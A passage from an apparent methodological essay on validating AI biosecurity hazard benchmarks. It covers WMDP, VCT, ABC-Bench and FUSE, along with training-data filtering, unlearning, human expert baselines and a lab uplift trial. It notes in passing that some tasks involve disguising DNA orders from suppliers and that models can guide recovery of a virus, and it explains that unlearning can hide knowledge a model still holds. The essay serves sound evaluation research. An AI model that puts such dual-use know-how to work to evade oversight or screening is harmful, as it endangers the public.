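The strength of that connection depends on how many of the answers are in the forget set. *SHRED* reports keyword counts of 92.9% for biology and 46.1% for cybersecurity. Its keywords are words of seven or more letters in the correct answers, excluding very common ones.

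The paper examines five of the matches for cyber questions and judges four of them unrelated to the knowledge in question. In one, the answer mentions a "special" character in a password and the matching text contains the word "specially". In another, the answer concerns a return address in a computer's memory, and the text refers to the address of a network device. The text in the fifth match teaches something close to the answer. From this, the paper estimates that the forget set could have taught the answers to 10–15% of the cyber questions.

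The estimate is very rough. Because only five matches were inspected and one was real, the true rate among all the matches could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, which would put the share of cyber questions with a real match between almost none and a third. The five were also the first matches the search found, not a random sample. A keyword search can also miss real overlap, since a text may teach the same fact in other words. No biology matches were inspected, so this analysis can't show how many of the 92.9% are incidental.

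The analysis helps to explain why unlearning methods differ so much in cybersecurity. *SHRED* works on particular words in the forget set and lowers the cyber score by only 3 to 5 points. RMU, which disrupts the processing of a whole subject, lowers it much further. *SHRED* suggests that RMU does this partly by damaging answers that the forget set never taught.

Some cyber questions also test skills that filtering the training data can't easily remove. One asks what a short computer program will print. A model answers by following the program step by step, which it could have learned from any programming textbook, so removing every text about hacking would leave that ability intact. Training records are better suited to defining groups for knowledge that comes from a limited set of documents than for skills that a model develops from its training data as a whole.

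### Independence and relevance

A researcher who builds a training-data filter has to decide how closely it should follow the test. A filter built from the sources of the questions will almost certainly lower the score, so a drop is weak evidence that the test is valid. A filter based on someone else's description of the hazard is a stricter check, but it may miss material the questions cover. If the score then stays high, either the test or the filter could be at fault.

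A researcher can work out the effect of each choice with the likelihood ratios used earlier for groups defined by scores and by source papers. The probabilities in the next table are again invented. They assume that the close filter lowers scores on a valid test 95% of the time and the distant filter does so 60% of the time, because it sometimes misses. They also assume that an invalid test shows a gap 60% of the time with the close filter and 10% of the time with the distant one. The researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 that the test is valid.

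| Filter | Likelihood ratio of a gap | Belief after a gap | Belief after no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from the test's sources | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Made from a separate account of the danger | 6 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Failing a check with the close filter could badly damage the case for a test, but this will seldom happen, and passing adds little support. Passing with the distant filter can support a test much more strongly, while failing counts for less because the filter may have missed relevant training data. The distant filter is the better choice for a researcher who expects the test to work. The close filter is a reasonable first check for someone who suspects that the test detects nothing, because a test that fails it is hardly worth a more expensive check.

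Statistical noise is another reason why researchers might prefer a close filter. If a filter removes a share c of a model's above-chance score S − 25, the expected fall is

fall = c · (S − 25)

In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, S was 43.2 on the 868 questions, and the strong filter removed about 47% of the excess, the observed fall of 8.5 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if the two models' answers are treated as independent. A filter half as effective would have produced a fall of about 4.3 points, which chance could explain. The same filter would lower a stronger model's score by more points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6% on the same questions. For a model at that level, the less effective filter would produce a fall of about 9 points, which would be easy to detect. Better models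 therefore make it easier to use a filter that is independent of the test.

### A filter by people who have not seen the test

A more independent experiment would begin with biosecurity specialists who had never seen WMDP's questions, topic list or forget set. They would describe what knowledge they think would help an attacker most and label a sample of documents accordingly. Engineers would build a filter from those labels and adjust it until it agreed with the specialists on new documents. Before anyone on the project ran the benchmark, the engineers would freeze the filter and publish which result would count against the benchmark.

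The engineers should train at least three models: one on the full collection, one on the collection without the hazardous texts, and one on the collection with the hazardous texts but without a similar amount of ordinary virology. If WMDP measures hazardous knowledge in particular, the second model should score lower on it than the third. If both score equally far below the first, WMDP probably measures virology in general, as the results with CUT suggest. The third model's filter would be difficult to build, because hazardous and ordinary virology share much of their vocabulary, and O'Brien and colleagues' word list could not separate them cleanly. Repeating each training run with a different random start would show how much scores vary by chance.

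Such a filter would miss some of the knowledge in the test, and researchers could use the gaps. After training, someone who had the questions but had not seen any scores could search the filtered texts and mark each question according to whether its answer was still there. The second model, trained on those texts, should do worse than the first on the questions whose answers were gone and about as well on the others. General damage would lower both sets of scores. If the filter removed the answers to 60% of the questions, the other 40% would serve as a comparison. The researcher would then no longer need to guess whether a small overall fall came from a bad test or an incomplete filter.

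Cost would be an obstacle, though not a huge one for a large company. *Deep Ignorance* did all its training runs from scratch under a $476,000 computing contract, and a single run took about five days on 128 specialised chips. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Specialists might be the larger expense, since Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on WMDP's questions and texts.

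*Deep Ignorance* is close to this design in most respects, but differs in the source of its filter. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a smaller experiment in which other researchers trained models of up to 500 million parameters on filtered data and found that the missing capabilities were hard to restore. By the time O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. According to the paper, none of the developers' documents gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they judged the results. Outsiders therefore cannot use these models as known groups, because only the developer knows which group each model belongs to and whether benchmark scores helped shape the filter.

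Even a complete record would define groups only for some kinds of danger. O'Brien and colleagues cite two projects in which filtering toxic and harmful text from training data sometimes made the resulting models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and poorly for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular knowledge. A record that virology papers were absent from the training data may therefore show that a model had little chance to learn virology, but it doesn't show how the model will respond when someone gives it those papers and asks for help.

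## Groups of people, and questions chosen because they separate them

People can also be grouped by their training records. A researcher can put virologists with a doctorate or five years of laboratory experience in the high group, and literature graduates in the low group, before anyone takes a test. These groups can still become circular through the choice of people or questions.

### Screening the experts

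A researcher who recruits experts online has good reason to check their expertise, and may be tempted to do so by setting some trial questions from the test and keeping the people who do well. Suppose forty virologists answer 30 trial questions each, and the researcher keeps the best twenty and reports their average score. Suppose also that virologists as a whole get 22% right, and that their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. Luck on 30 questions adds a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, which brings the standard deviation of the observed scores to about 11 points. The best half will average about 31%.

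On new questions, the same twenty people would average about 27%, so four of the nine extra points were luck. The other five remain because these twenty are better at questions of this kind, though perhaps only because they are good at exams. Either way, the researcher has reported the score of virologists who do well on the test as the score of virologists in general.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) chose the experts for *ABC-Bench* by credentials. The hazard benchmark's tasks for AI systems are to design DNA fragments, to disguise fragments so that DNA suppliers would not recognise a dangerous order, and to program a laboratory robot. For comparison, the researchers recruited people with a doctorate in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience, who also had at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming. They checked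 résumés and allowed up to five hours per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on the three tasks.

Even here, performance could have influenced who stayed in the group. Reviewers had to approve each piece of work before a participant could start the next, and payment depended on "reasonable effort". If reviewers had turned away people whose first answers were poor, the later averages would come from a group partly selected by score. Liu and colleagues report excluding only two submissions, both incomplete. Nine people completed the robot task, with an average score of 0.20. If both excluded submissions were for that task and had been counted as zero, the average would have been 0.16.

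ABC-Bench had no novice group, but Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave its fragment task to people who could program and had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those working without AI scored 0.167, half the experts' 0.33. However, the experts' average has a standard error of 0.12, so chance alone could explain the difference, and the two groups may not have had identical instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest that biologists might not do much better because they would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool, whereas the benchmark required them to write a program.

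That result counts against the fragment task as a measure of biological expertise. It also supports choosing groups by résumé, because a laboratory that had admitted only experts who passed the task could not have obtained it.

### Keeping the questions that experts pass

Even with properly chosen groups, an author who keeps only the questions that separated them will report an inflated gap between their scores, as in the earlier example of the virologists and literature students. How much of the gap is real depends on the pool of questions. Suppose two experts and three non-experts answer each of 400 four-choice questions, and the author keeps those that both experts get right and at least two non-experts get wrong.

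On the questions that survive, the experts' accuracy is 100% by definition. If q is a non-expert's true chance of answering a question correctly, the expected accuracy of the non-experts on the surviving questions is

q(1 − q)² / [(1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)²]

The numerator is a third of the probability that exactly one of the three is right, and the denominator is the probability that at most one is. For q = 0.4, the result is 22%. The table gives the expected gaps for three invented pools of questions.

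| True accuracy of experts and non-experts | True gap on all 400 | Questions kept | Gap among the people who tried them out | Gap among new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% on every question | 0 points | 41 | 78 points | 0 points |
| 60% and 35% on every question | 25 points | 103 | 79 points | 25 points |
| 80% and 30% on half, 40% and 40% on the rest | 25 points | 121 | 81 points | 41 points |

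Among the people who tried out the questions, the gap between experts and the others is close to 80 points in every row, even the one where the experts know nothing the others don't. The gap reflects the author's rule for choosing questions and gives almost no information about the questions themselves.

The last row shows why authors should not give up selecting questions this way. The pool contains both good and useless questions, and the rule mostly discards the useless ones, so new experts and new non-experts differ by 41 points on the finished test instead of 25. The author can't learn the size of this improvement from the original answers, which suggest a gap twice as large.

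Reporting the original experts' score as a human baseline creates a further problem when evaluating AI. A model that scores 73% on the questions in the last row would seem to fall far short of experts at 100%, even though new experts would also score 73%.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to the same report.

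Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Experts scored 22.2%, according to Zhang and colleagues, and 21.1% on the questions without images. The two figures probably come from largely the same answers, so one does not replicate the other.

Zhang and colleagues also recruited a low group of ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and sociology, and gave them 60 VCT questions. Without AI, the novices scored 5.1%. On a related test about handling human pathogens, the novices scored 10.4% and experts 31.0%.

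The novices' side of this comparison is independent. Zhang and colleagues classified novices by their self-reported education. The novices answered questions that already existed, so their failures could not have determined which questions the test contained. The researchers who collected the answers also had no access to the VCT answer key.

The experts had not seen the questions before answering, so they could not have memorised the answers. But if their answers also helped decide which questions stayed in the test, that selection would have affected their 22.2% score. Discarding questions they got wrong would have raised it, and discarding questions they found easy would have lowered it. Anyone citing the figure as validation should first check that different experts did the filtering.

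The two groups also worked under different conditions. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to 90 minutes, which would tend to narrow the gap between them. The novices were mostly paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, which may have widened it.

The fourfold difference in scores also makes the difference in knowledge sound larger than it is. Suppose every question had six statements and people judged each one independently. A person who judged each statement correctly with probability a would get a⁶ of the questions right. The experts' 22.2% then corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and the novices' 5.1% to about 61%, where guessing gives 50%. Real statements are not independent, but the calculation shows how all-or-nothing marking can turn a moderate gap in knowledge into a large gap in scores. It also puts novices' scores so close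 to zero that the test can hardly distinguish a complete beginner from someone who has learned a little.

The two groups differ so broadly that the gap between them supports only limited conclusions. Virologists know more than film graduates about cells, laboratory equipment and scientific English, as well as viruses. Any hard biology exam would probably separate the two groups, just as a general virology exam separated the models that Li and colleagues had treated with CUT.

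### New people, sorted by credentials

To avoid both kinds of circularity, researchers should freeze the questions and then test people who had no part in writing, reviewing or trying them out. They should write down in advance which degrees and how much bench experience qualify someone for each group, and have a recruiter who has never seen the test do the sorting. They must not remove anyone already admitted because of a poor score. A rule for handling careless participants can use missing answers or time spent, as long as nobody changes it after seeing the scores.

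I would include at least one group close to the experts, such as molecular biologists who have never worked with viruses. If they score as well as the virologists, the test measures general laboratory biology. About twenty people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, if each person answers 30 questions and true accuracies vary by the 8 points assumed above.

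Liu and colleagues note that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and recommend testing several kinds. Credentials are only a proxy for practical skill. A virologist who has spent twenty years managing a department may have a longer publication list than a postdoctoral researcher but be much worse at rescuing a contaminated culture. Hours of recent bench work would be a better way to sort people for a test of practical troubleshooting.

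A successful comparison would support the claim that the test detects virological knowledge in people, but it is weaker evidence about models. Someone who can diagnose a failed experiment on paper has usually run many experiments, so a person's score is also evidence of practical ability. A language model may have learned the same diagnosis from text. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on VCT, even within the experts' own specialities. That model ranks with the best virologists by score, but researchers can measure separately whether it can help a beginner as much as a virologist could.

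### Sorting models by what they help people do

A researcher could put a model in the high group because people who used it accomplished something that people without it could not. That result would be evidence about the claim of hazard, which training records and credentials cannot settle.

The outcome has to be something other than a score on the test being validated. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to AI models scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 5.1% for those without, and they describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate across all the task sets. These results are useful measurements of how much the models help people answer such questions, but using them to sort models for a validation of VCT would be circular.

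Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured success at laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

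The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a trial of this size, a difference of one person is no evidence that AI helped or hindered.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of which were reached by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a substantial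 one.

### Why the trial does not supply a high group

This trial did not establish a difference, so the models cannot serve as a known high group. It would be equally wrong to put them in the low group, because the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the much lower rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group, by the standard formula.

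A larger trial of the same design still could not validate VCT, because that requires outcomes for individual models whose scores differ. Participants could switch between models or use several at once, so the outcome cannot be attributed to any one model. Hong and colleagues also chose the models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial had no low-scoring models for comparison. That choice was sensible for a study of risk, and it does not make the laboratory outcome circular.

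The result is some evidence that a model can beat most virologists on VCT without being able to stand in for one. If it could, novices using such a model should have completed the work far more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right fragments from a list and a method for joining them. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a workable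 combination and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

This changes what the low success rate means, because choosing fragments is a task done on paper. Some participants failed because the models gave them bad advice, which a written test of fragment selection might have predicted. VCT could therefore be a fair measure of troubleshooting knowledge and still have little bearing on this trial, because many participants went wrong before they had anything to troubleshoot. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to newer models.

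Outcomes also depend on the user. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the people behind the trial points out that it measured the models' ability combined with the participants' skill in using them. For example, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a sick culture might have been the quickest way to get help. The same model could therefore belong in the high group when experienced users test it and in the low group when beginners do.

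A null result would be much easier to interpret if the trial had a third group of novices who could exchange messages with human virologists chosen by their credentials. If these novices completed the work far more often than the internet group, we would know that the trial can detect expert help, and a model that made no difference could credibly be placed in the low group. If they did no better, the tasks are probably too hard for a beginner to complete in eight weeks with any adviser's help, and the trial could not sort models at all.

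A filtered model and its unfiltered twin, like those O'Brien and colleagues trained, would be a better pair of models to compare than an old model and a new one. Their models were probably too weak to help anyone in a laboratory, so someone would have to build a stronger pair first.

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and relies on the 153-person trial for its randomised result. It also cites work indicating that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Accuracy here describes the model's answers, and the trial suggests that a beginner may not manage to follow them.

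METR proposes running trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks that companies use in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT, but most of the cost was fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. The slowness of trials is a serious problem for decisions about releasing models, since four new frontier models came out while the first trial was running. It matters less for validating a benchmark, because a model that nobody uses any more can still be a known member of a group, provided its developer keeps it available for testing.

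## Checking group membership with a second test

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and developers seldom publish full training records. A researcher may therefore have to use another test to check whether an unlearned model belongs in the low group. If the model scores near chance on a hazard benchmark, she can measure its knowledge another way and see whether the results agree.

The second test can refute the label more easily than it can confirm it. If it finds the knowledge, the model does not belong in the low group. If it finds nothing, either the knowledge is gone or the test missed it. Suppose the researcher starts with a belief of 0.5 that the knowledge is gone, and the test detects surviving knowledge with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After a negative result, her belief should be

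1 / (2 − s)

That comes to 0.67 if the test succeeds with half of the models that still have the knowledge, and 0.91 if it succeeds with 90% of them. Another test with a 90% success rate would raise her belief to 0.99 if it failed independently of the first, but would leave it at 0.91 if it always missed the same models. A second test can therefore certify that a model lacks the knowledge only if its success rate is known for models that have the knowledge but do not show it, and if its failures have different causes from the benchmark's. Li and colleagues also used second tests to support WMDP, namely withheld questions and a linear probe, but both kept WMDP's question format.

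### Rewording and open-ended questions

The easiest second test is to ask for the same facts in other words. This can expose a model that has only learned to avoid one phrasing, but rewording does not always improve a measure. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 measures of unlearning on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. It used Dorna and colleagues' design, with 30 models that had learned the target facts and 30 that had not. With rewording, the AUC of ROUGE, the word-overlap score, rose from 0.72 to 0.83, while the AUC of the correct answer's probability fell from 0.82 to 0.71. With so few models, chance could account for part of either change.

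Open-ended questions also change the format. A model can no longer pick the longest option or favour the letter A, but its answers need grading. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing the dangerous capabilities of commercial models, used another language model to score answers from 0 to 100 for how much practical help they would give an attacker. Three experts graded 50 of the answers without seeing the grader's scores, and they agreed closely with one another. The grader's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.63, and its scores were 18 points higher on average. A grader this lenient could credit a treated model with knowledge just because its answer was fluent.

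### Retraining on part of the facts

Retraining a model can reveal knowledge that questioning alone does not. A researcher divides the supposedly forgotten facts into two sets, trains the model on one, and asks it about the other. If the model then answers correctly, it must have kept the facts in the second set in some form. Deeb and Roger proposed a test of this kind in 2024.

The facts used for retraining must not allow the model to infer the remaining facts. Birth dates of unrelated invented authors easily meet this condition, but a model taught half of virology could infer some of the other half. A control model that never learned any of the facts shows how much of the improvement comes from inference or from practice at answering. The experiment in *SHRED* included such a control. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem further by retraining on text with no particular connection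 to biology.

Researchers have recovered knowledge from models whose benchmark scores were near chance, so such a score does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. A failed attempt at recovery does not prove it either, because a different kind of retraining might have succeeded. Successful retraining is also inconclusive, because any capable model will learn a fact if someone teaches it for long enough. A useful standard is therefore that the treated model should learn the facts no faster than a similar model that never knew them.

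### Copying activations between models

Lee and colleagues also developed the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which uses a model's activations instead of its answers. It requires a full model that learned the target facts, a reference model that never did, and the unlearned model being tested. All three process the same text, which contains a question and its correct answer.

Researchers take the reference model's activations at one layer, at the positions where it predicts the answer, and copy them into the full model, whose remaining layers then process them. If the full model normally carries the fact at that layer, copying removes it, and the correct answer becomes less probable. The average fall in log-probability over the answer's tokens is Δ₁. Repeating the procedure with the unlearned model's activations gives Δ₂. If unlearning erased the fact, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁. If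 the fact is still there, the full model can recover it from the copied activations, and Δ₂ will be close to zero.

For each fact, Lee and colleagues keep only the layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05 and compute

UDS = Σ Δ₁ · r / Σ Δ₁

where r is Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the sums run over those layers. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means that the unlearned model carries no more of it than the reference model. The score for a model is the average over all the facts.

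The table compares UDS with some other measures. For the last column, Lee and colleagues trained the unlearned models and the reference model once through all the target facts, then compared how much each measure changed. A value of 1 means the measure changed equally for both. They included only models that counted as unlearned by that same measure and had kept at least 80% of the full model's general usefulness.

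| Measure | What it uses | AUC | Stability under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | Activations copied into the full model | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Truth Ratio | Probability of a right answer compared with a wrong one | 0.947 | 0.234 |
| Logit Lens | Activations decoded directly into words | 0.927 | 0.812 |
| Extraction Strength | How much of an answer the model must see to complete it | 0.891 | 0.770 |
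| Fisher | Sensitivity of the weights to the target facts | 0.712 | 0.946 |
| CKA | Similarity of activations to the reference model's | 0.648 | 0.013 |

Of the 900 possible pairs of one model that had learned the facts and one that had not, UDS put about 26 in the wrong order and Truth Ratio about 48. The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so UDS's lead may be due to chance. The difference between them is clearer in the last column. Truth Ratio was good at telling the two groups of models apart, but once retraining began, its score changed very differently in the unlearned models than in the reference model. CKA did badly on both tests, probably because unlearning and retraining can rearrange a model's activations without adding or removing any facts.

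In another check, Lee and colleagues applied UDS to models trained without 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the target facts. At the smallest model size, the scores were 0.00, 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. The first and last scores were bound to be about right, because copying the full model's activations into itself changes nothing and the reference model defines a score of 1. The two middle scores could have been wrong, but they were close to the true shares of missing facts.

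UDS would be hard to apply to hazardous biology because researchers seldom have a suitable reference model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which are natural candidates, were trained separately from scratch, so their layers probably represent the same text differently from the unfiltered model's layers. If so, copying activations between them would garble even facts that both models have learned. The TOFU models avoid this problem because they all start from the same trained model.

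Researchers without a reference model can skip the first stage and average Δ₂, which requires only the unlearned model and the original. This shorter version ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as UDS did, with a correlation of 0.994. The close match is unsurprising because both use Δ₂. The shorter version has no value that corresponds to complete ignorance, so it can help an engineer choose between two methods but cannot show that either model belongs in the low group.

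A low UDS is easier to interpret than a high one. The full model cannot recover a fact from activations that do not carry it, so a low score is good evidence that the fact survives. A score near 1 might mean that the fact is gone, or that the unlearning method scrambled the activations too badly for the full model to use them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot distinguish the two, and recommend checking general abilities as well. RMU deliberately disrupts activations, yet its best configuration scored only 0.67 on the TOFU facts. That is below 0.77, the boundary that best separated the two groups of models, so even this configuration would not count as ignorant.

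### Suppressed and absent knowledge

Some unlearning methods train a model to answer "I don't know". In one such model, Lee and colleagues found an average UDS of 0.076 over 361 facts, so the model had mostly learned not to give the answers. The scores were 0.025 for people's names and 0.038 for book titles, so nearly all of those facts were still in the model. Yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, perhaps because "I don't know" partly contradicts a yes or a no but has no connection with a particular name.

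Whether this model belongs in the low group depends on the construct the benchmark is supposed to measure. If the construct is what a model tells its users, the model belongs there and a low score is correct. If it is what the model holds, the model belongs in the high group and a low score is an error. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same difficulty with aggressiveness. One psychologist uses the word only for open attacks on others, and another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not, so an investigator has to specify the construct clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

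The choice depends on who has access to the weights. A company that controls all access to its model can reasonably test only the model's outputs, because users cannot reach any other knowledge it retains. Once anyone can download and retrain the weights, the knowledge left in them matters more. For an ordinary model, one benchmark score usually measures both outputs and retained knowledge. Unlearning can suppress the outputs without removing the knowledge, which makes unlearned models awkward to use as known groups.

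A filter can also make the replies users receive differ from what the model would say without it. Jin and colleagues tested how well twelve commercial models resisted requests for dangerous help, and counted an empty reply as a successful refusal. Claude Opus 4 sent no content in 68% of its turns. Its defence score was 89.9 out of 100 overall, but 72.8 in the conversations where it gave at least one visible reply. Jin and colleagues think the empty replies came from a filter in front of the model. The score of 89.9 describes the service customers use, while 72.8 comes closer to describing the model, although the filter also affected which conversations were left to score.

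### Agreement for a bad reason

Two tests may agree because they share a fault, most obviously in their format. Cronbach and Meehl mention a data-interpretation test whose scores depended partly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Scores on a second test with the same answer options would probably depend on that tendency too, so the two would correlate even if neither measured reasoning. Similarly, an unlearned model that chooses answers by their position will do badly on any number of multiple-choice tests.

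The same authors may also bring the same habits to both tests. In WMDP's biology questions, the longest option is often the right one. If the same people wrote a second test, it might share this pattern, and a model that favoured long answers might do well on both. If they worked from one list of topics, both tests would have the same gaps, so a model that had lost only its knowledge of the listed topics would do equally badly on both.

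Graders can share faults too. Jin and colleagues had five other language models regrade 360 of the written answers. These graders' average scores were 1 to 8 points below the main grader's, depending on which company's model had written the answer. On their smaller sample, the experts averaged 18 points below the main grader. So the other graders were probably lenient too, and their agreement with the main grader did not show this.

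Two measures can agree just because they share a scoring rule. In FUSE, models with higher defence scores tended to have lower expected harm (correlation −0.86). Jin and colleagues note that this is "partly by construction", because both measures treat an empty reply as safe.

General ability is the hardest shared cause to remove. Strong models tend to do better than weak ones on almost every test, including those with different formats and authors. If two tests each correlate 0.8 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which would look like decent support for both.

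### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Researchers can allow for shared causes by predicting which tests should agree and which should not. Convergent evidence is a correlation between measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with measures of other things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. Their scores should correlate, but if each correlates just as highly with a geography test, there is no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

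Kearns examined 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems, using results from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64, the same as in the invented example above. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task on sports and one on truth-telling, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up details in a list. Controlling for the models' size reduced the average to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but not most.

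Kearns then looked for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain all the scores. A conventional analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the tasks. He regards this factor largely as a stand-in for model size. His own method accounts for size and allows scores to level off near 0% and 100%. It produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. He obtained almost the same split when he allowed for the levelling-off but left size out, so the dominant factor may result more from the scale on which he measured the scores than from the size of the models. The number of separate abilities that a researcher finds depends heavily on the statistical assumptions.

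For a hazard benchmark T, a second test U and a general exam G, the correlation that remains after allowing for G is

(r_TU − r_TG · r_UG) / √[(1 − r_TG²)(1 − r_UG²)]

If T and U each correlate 0.8 with G and 0.8 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for G is 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44. If they correlate only 0.64 with each other, it is zero. A general exam is a weak choice for G, though, because any two biology tests might still correlate after controlling for it. Showing that T and U measure hazardous virology in particular would require G to be an exam in ordinary virology.

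Cronbach and Meehl use correlations in a similar way to put limits on how much of a test reflects the construct. Suppose that someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant, so the relevant share is between 36% and 84%. By the same reasoning, if specifically hazardous knowledge is defined as separate from ordinary virology, and a hazard benchmark correlated 0.8 with an ordinary virology exam, at most 36% of the benchmark's variation could reflect hazardous knowledge.

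These predictions need a theory of how the abilities relate. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should write down such a theory before they build a benchmark. A nomological network, a term from Cronbach and Meehl, is a set of expected relations among constructs and observable results. Freiesleben's example is reasoning, which in human psychology should correlate with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. If two groups independently write tests of the same narrow task, scores on the two tests should correlate strongly. He thinks the approach may suit language models better than people, because researchers can easily give the same model many more tests.

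A network for hazardous biology might predict that WMDP scores correlate more with open-ended questions about enhanced pathogens than with multiple-choice questions about chemistry. This comparison tests whether sharing a subject matters more than sharing a format. If the chemistry test correlated more strongly, the multiple-choice format would probably explain much of WMDP's apparent success with unlearned models.

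### The knowledge score in FUSE

FUSE would be a natural place to collect such evidence, since it measures several properties of the same twelve models. Its knowledge score comes from 3,773 four-choice questions in biology and chemistry. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

where 0.25 allows for guessing. Jin and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty from the twelve models' pooled results, and then choose the θ that best explains each model's answers.

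The ranking by θ almost exactly matches the ranking by simple accuracy, and it hardly changes when one model is left out of the difficulty estimates. Only 304 of the questions concern specifically hazardous material, and accuracy on those correlates 0.93 with accuracy on all the questions. These checks all use the same collection of questions. They support the precision of the θ score, but it can still measure general science or skill at multiple choice.

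Jin and colleagues also compared knowledge with their own measures of defence and harm, and found correlations of 0.56 and 0.47. With twelve models, both are too uncertain to count as established. Neither measure is a second test of knowledge, because the three experts graded refusals and harmful answers, not what any model knew. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their knowledge results "do not establish external construct validity". A simple next step would be for experts to question the twelve models at length and rank their knowledge without seeing θ. Giving the models an ordinary science exam as well would show whether any agreement between that ranking and θ reflected more than general ability.

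### The experimenter's regress

The second test also needs to be validated. If a researcher validates it using models she classified as unlearned from their benchmark scores, her argument is circular again. If she uses a third test instead, that test needs to be validated too.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, called a problem of this kind the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). His main case was the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large metal bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists could judge a detector by its results only if they already knew whether such waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins argued that the experiments alone could not have ended the dispute, and that physicists' judgements about whose work to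 trust helped end it.

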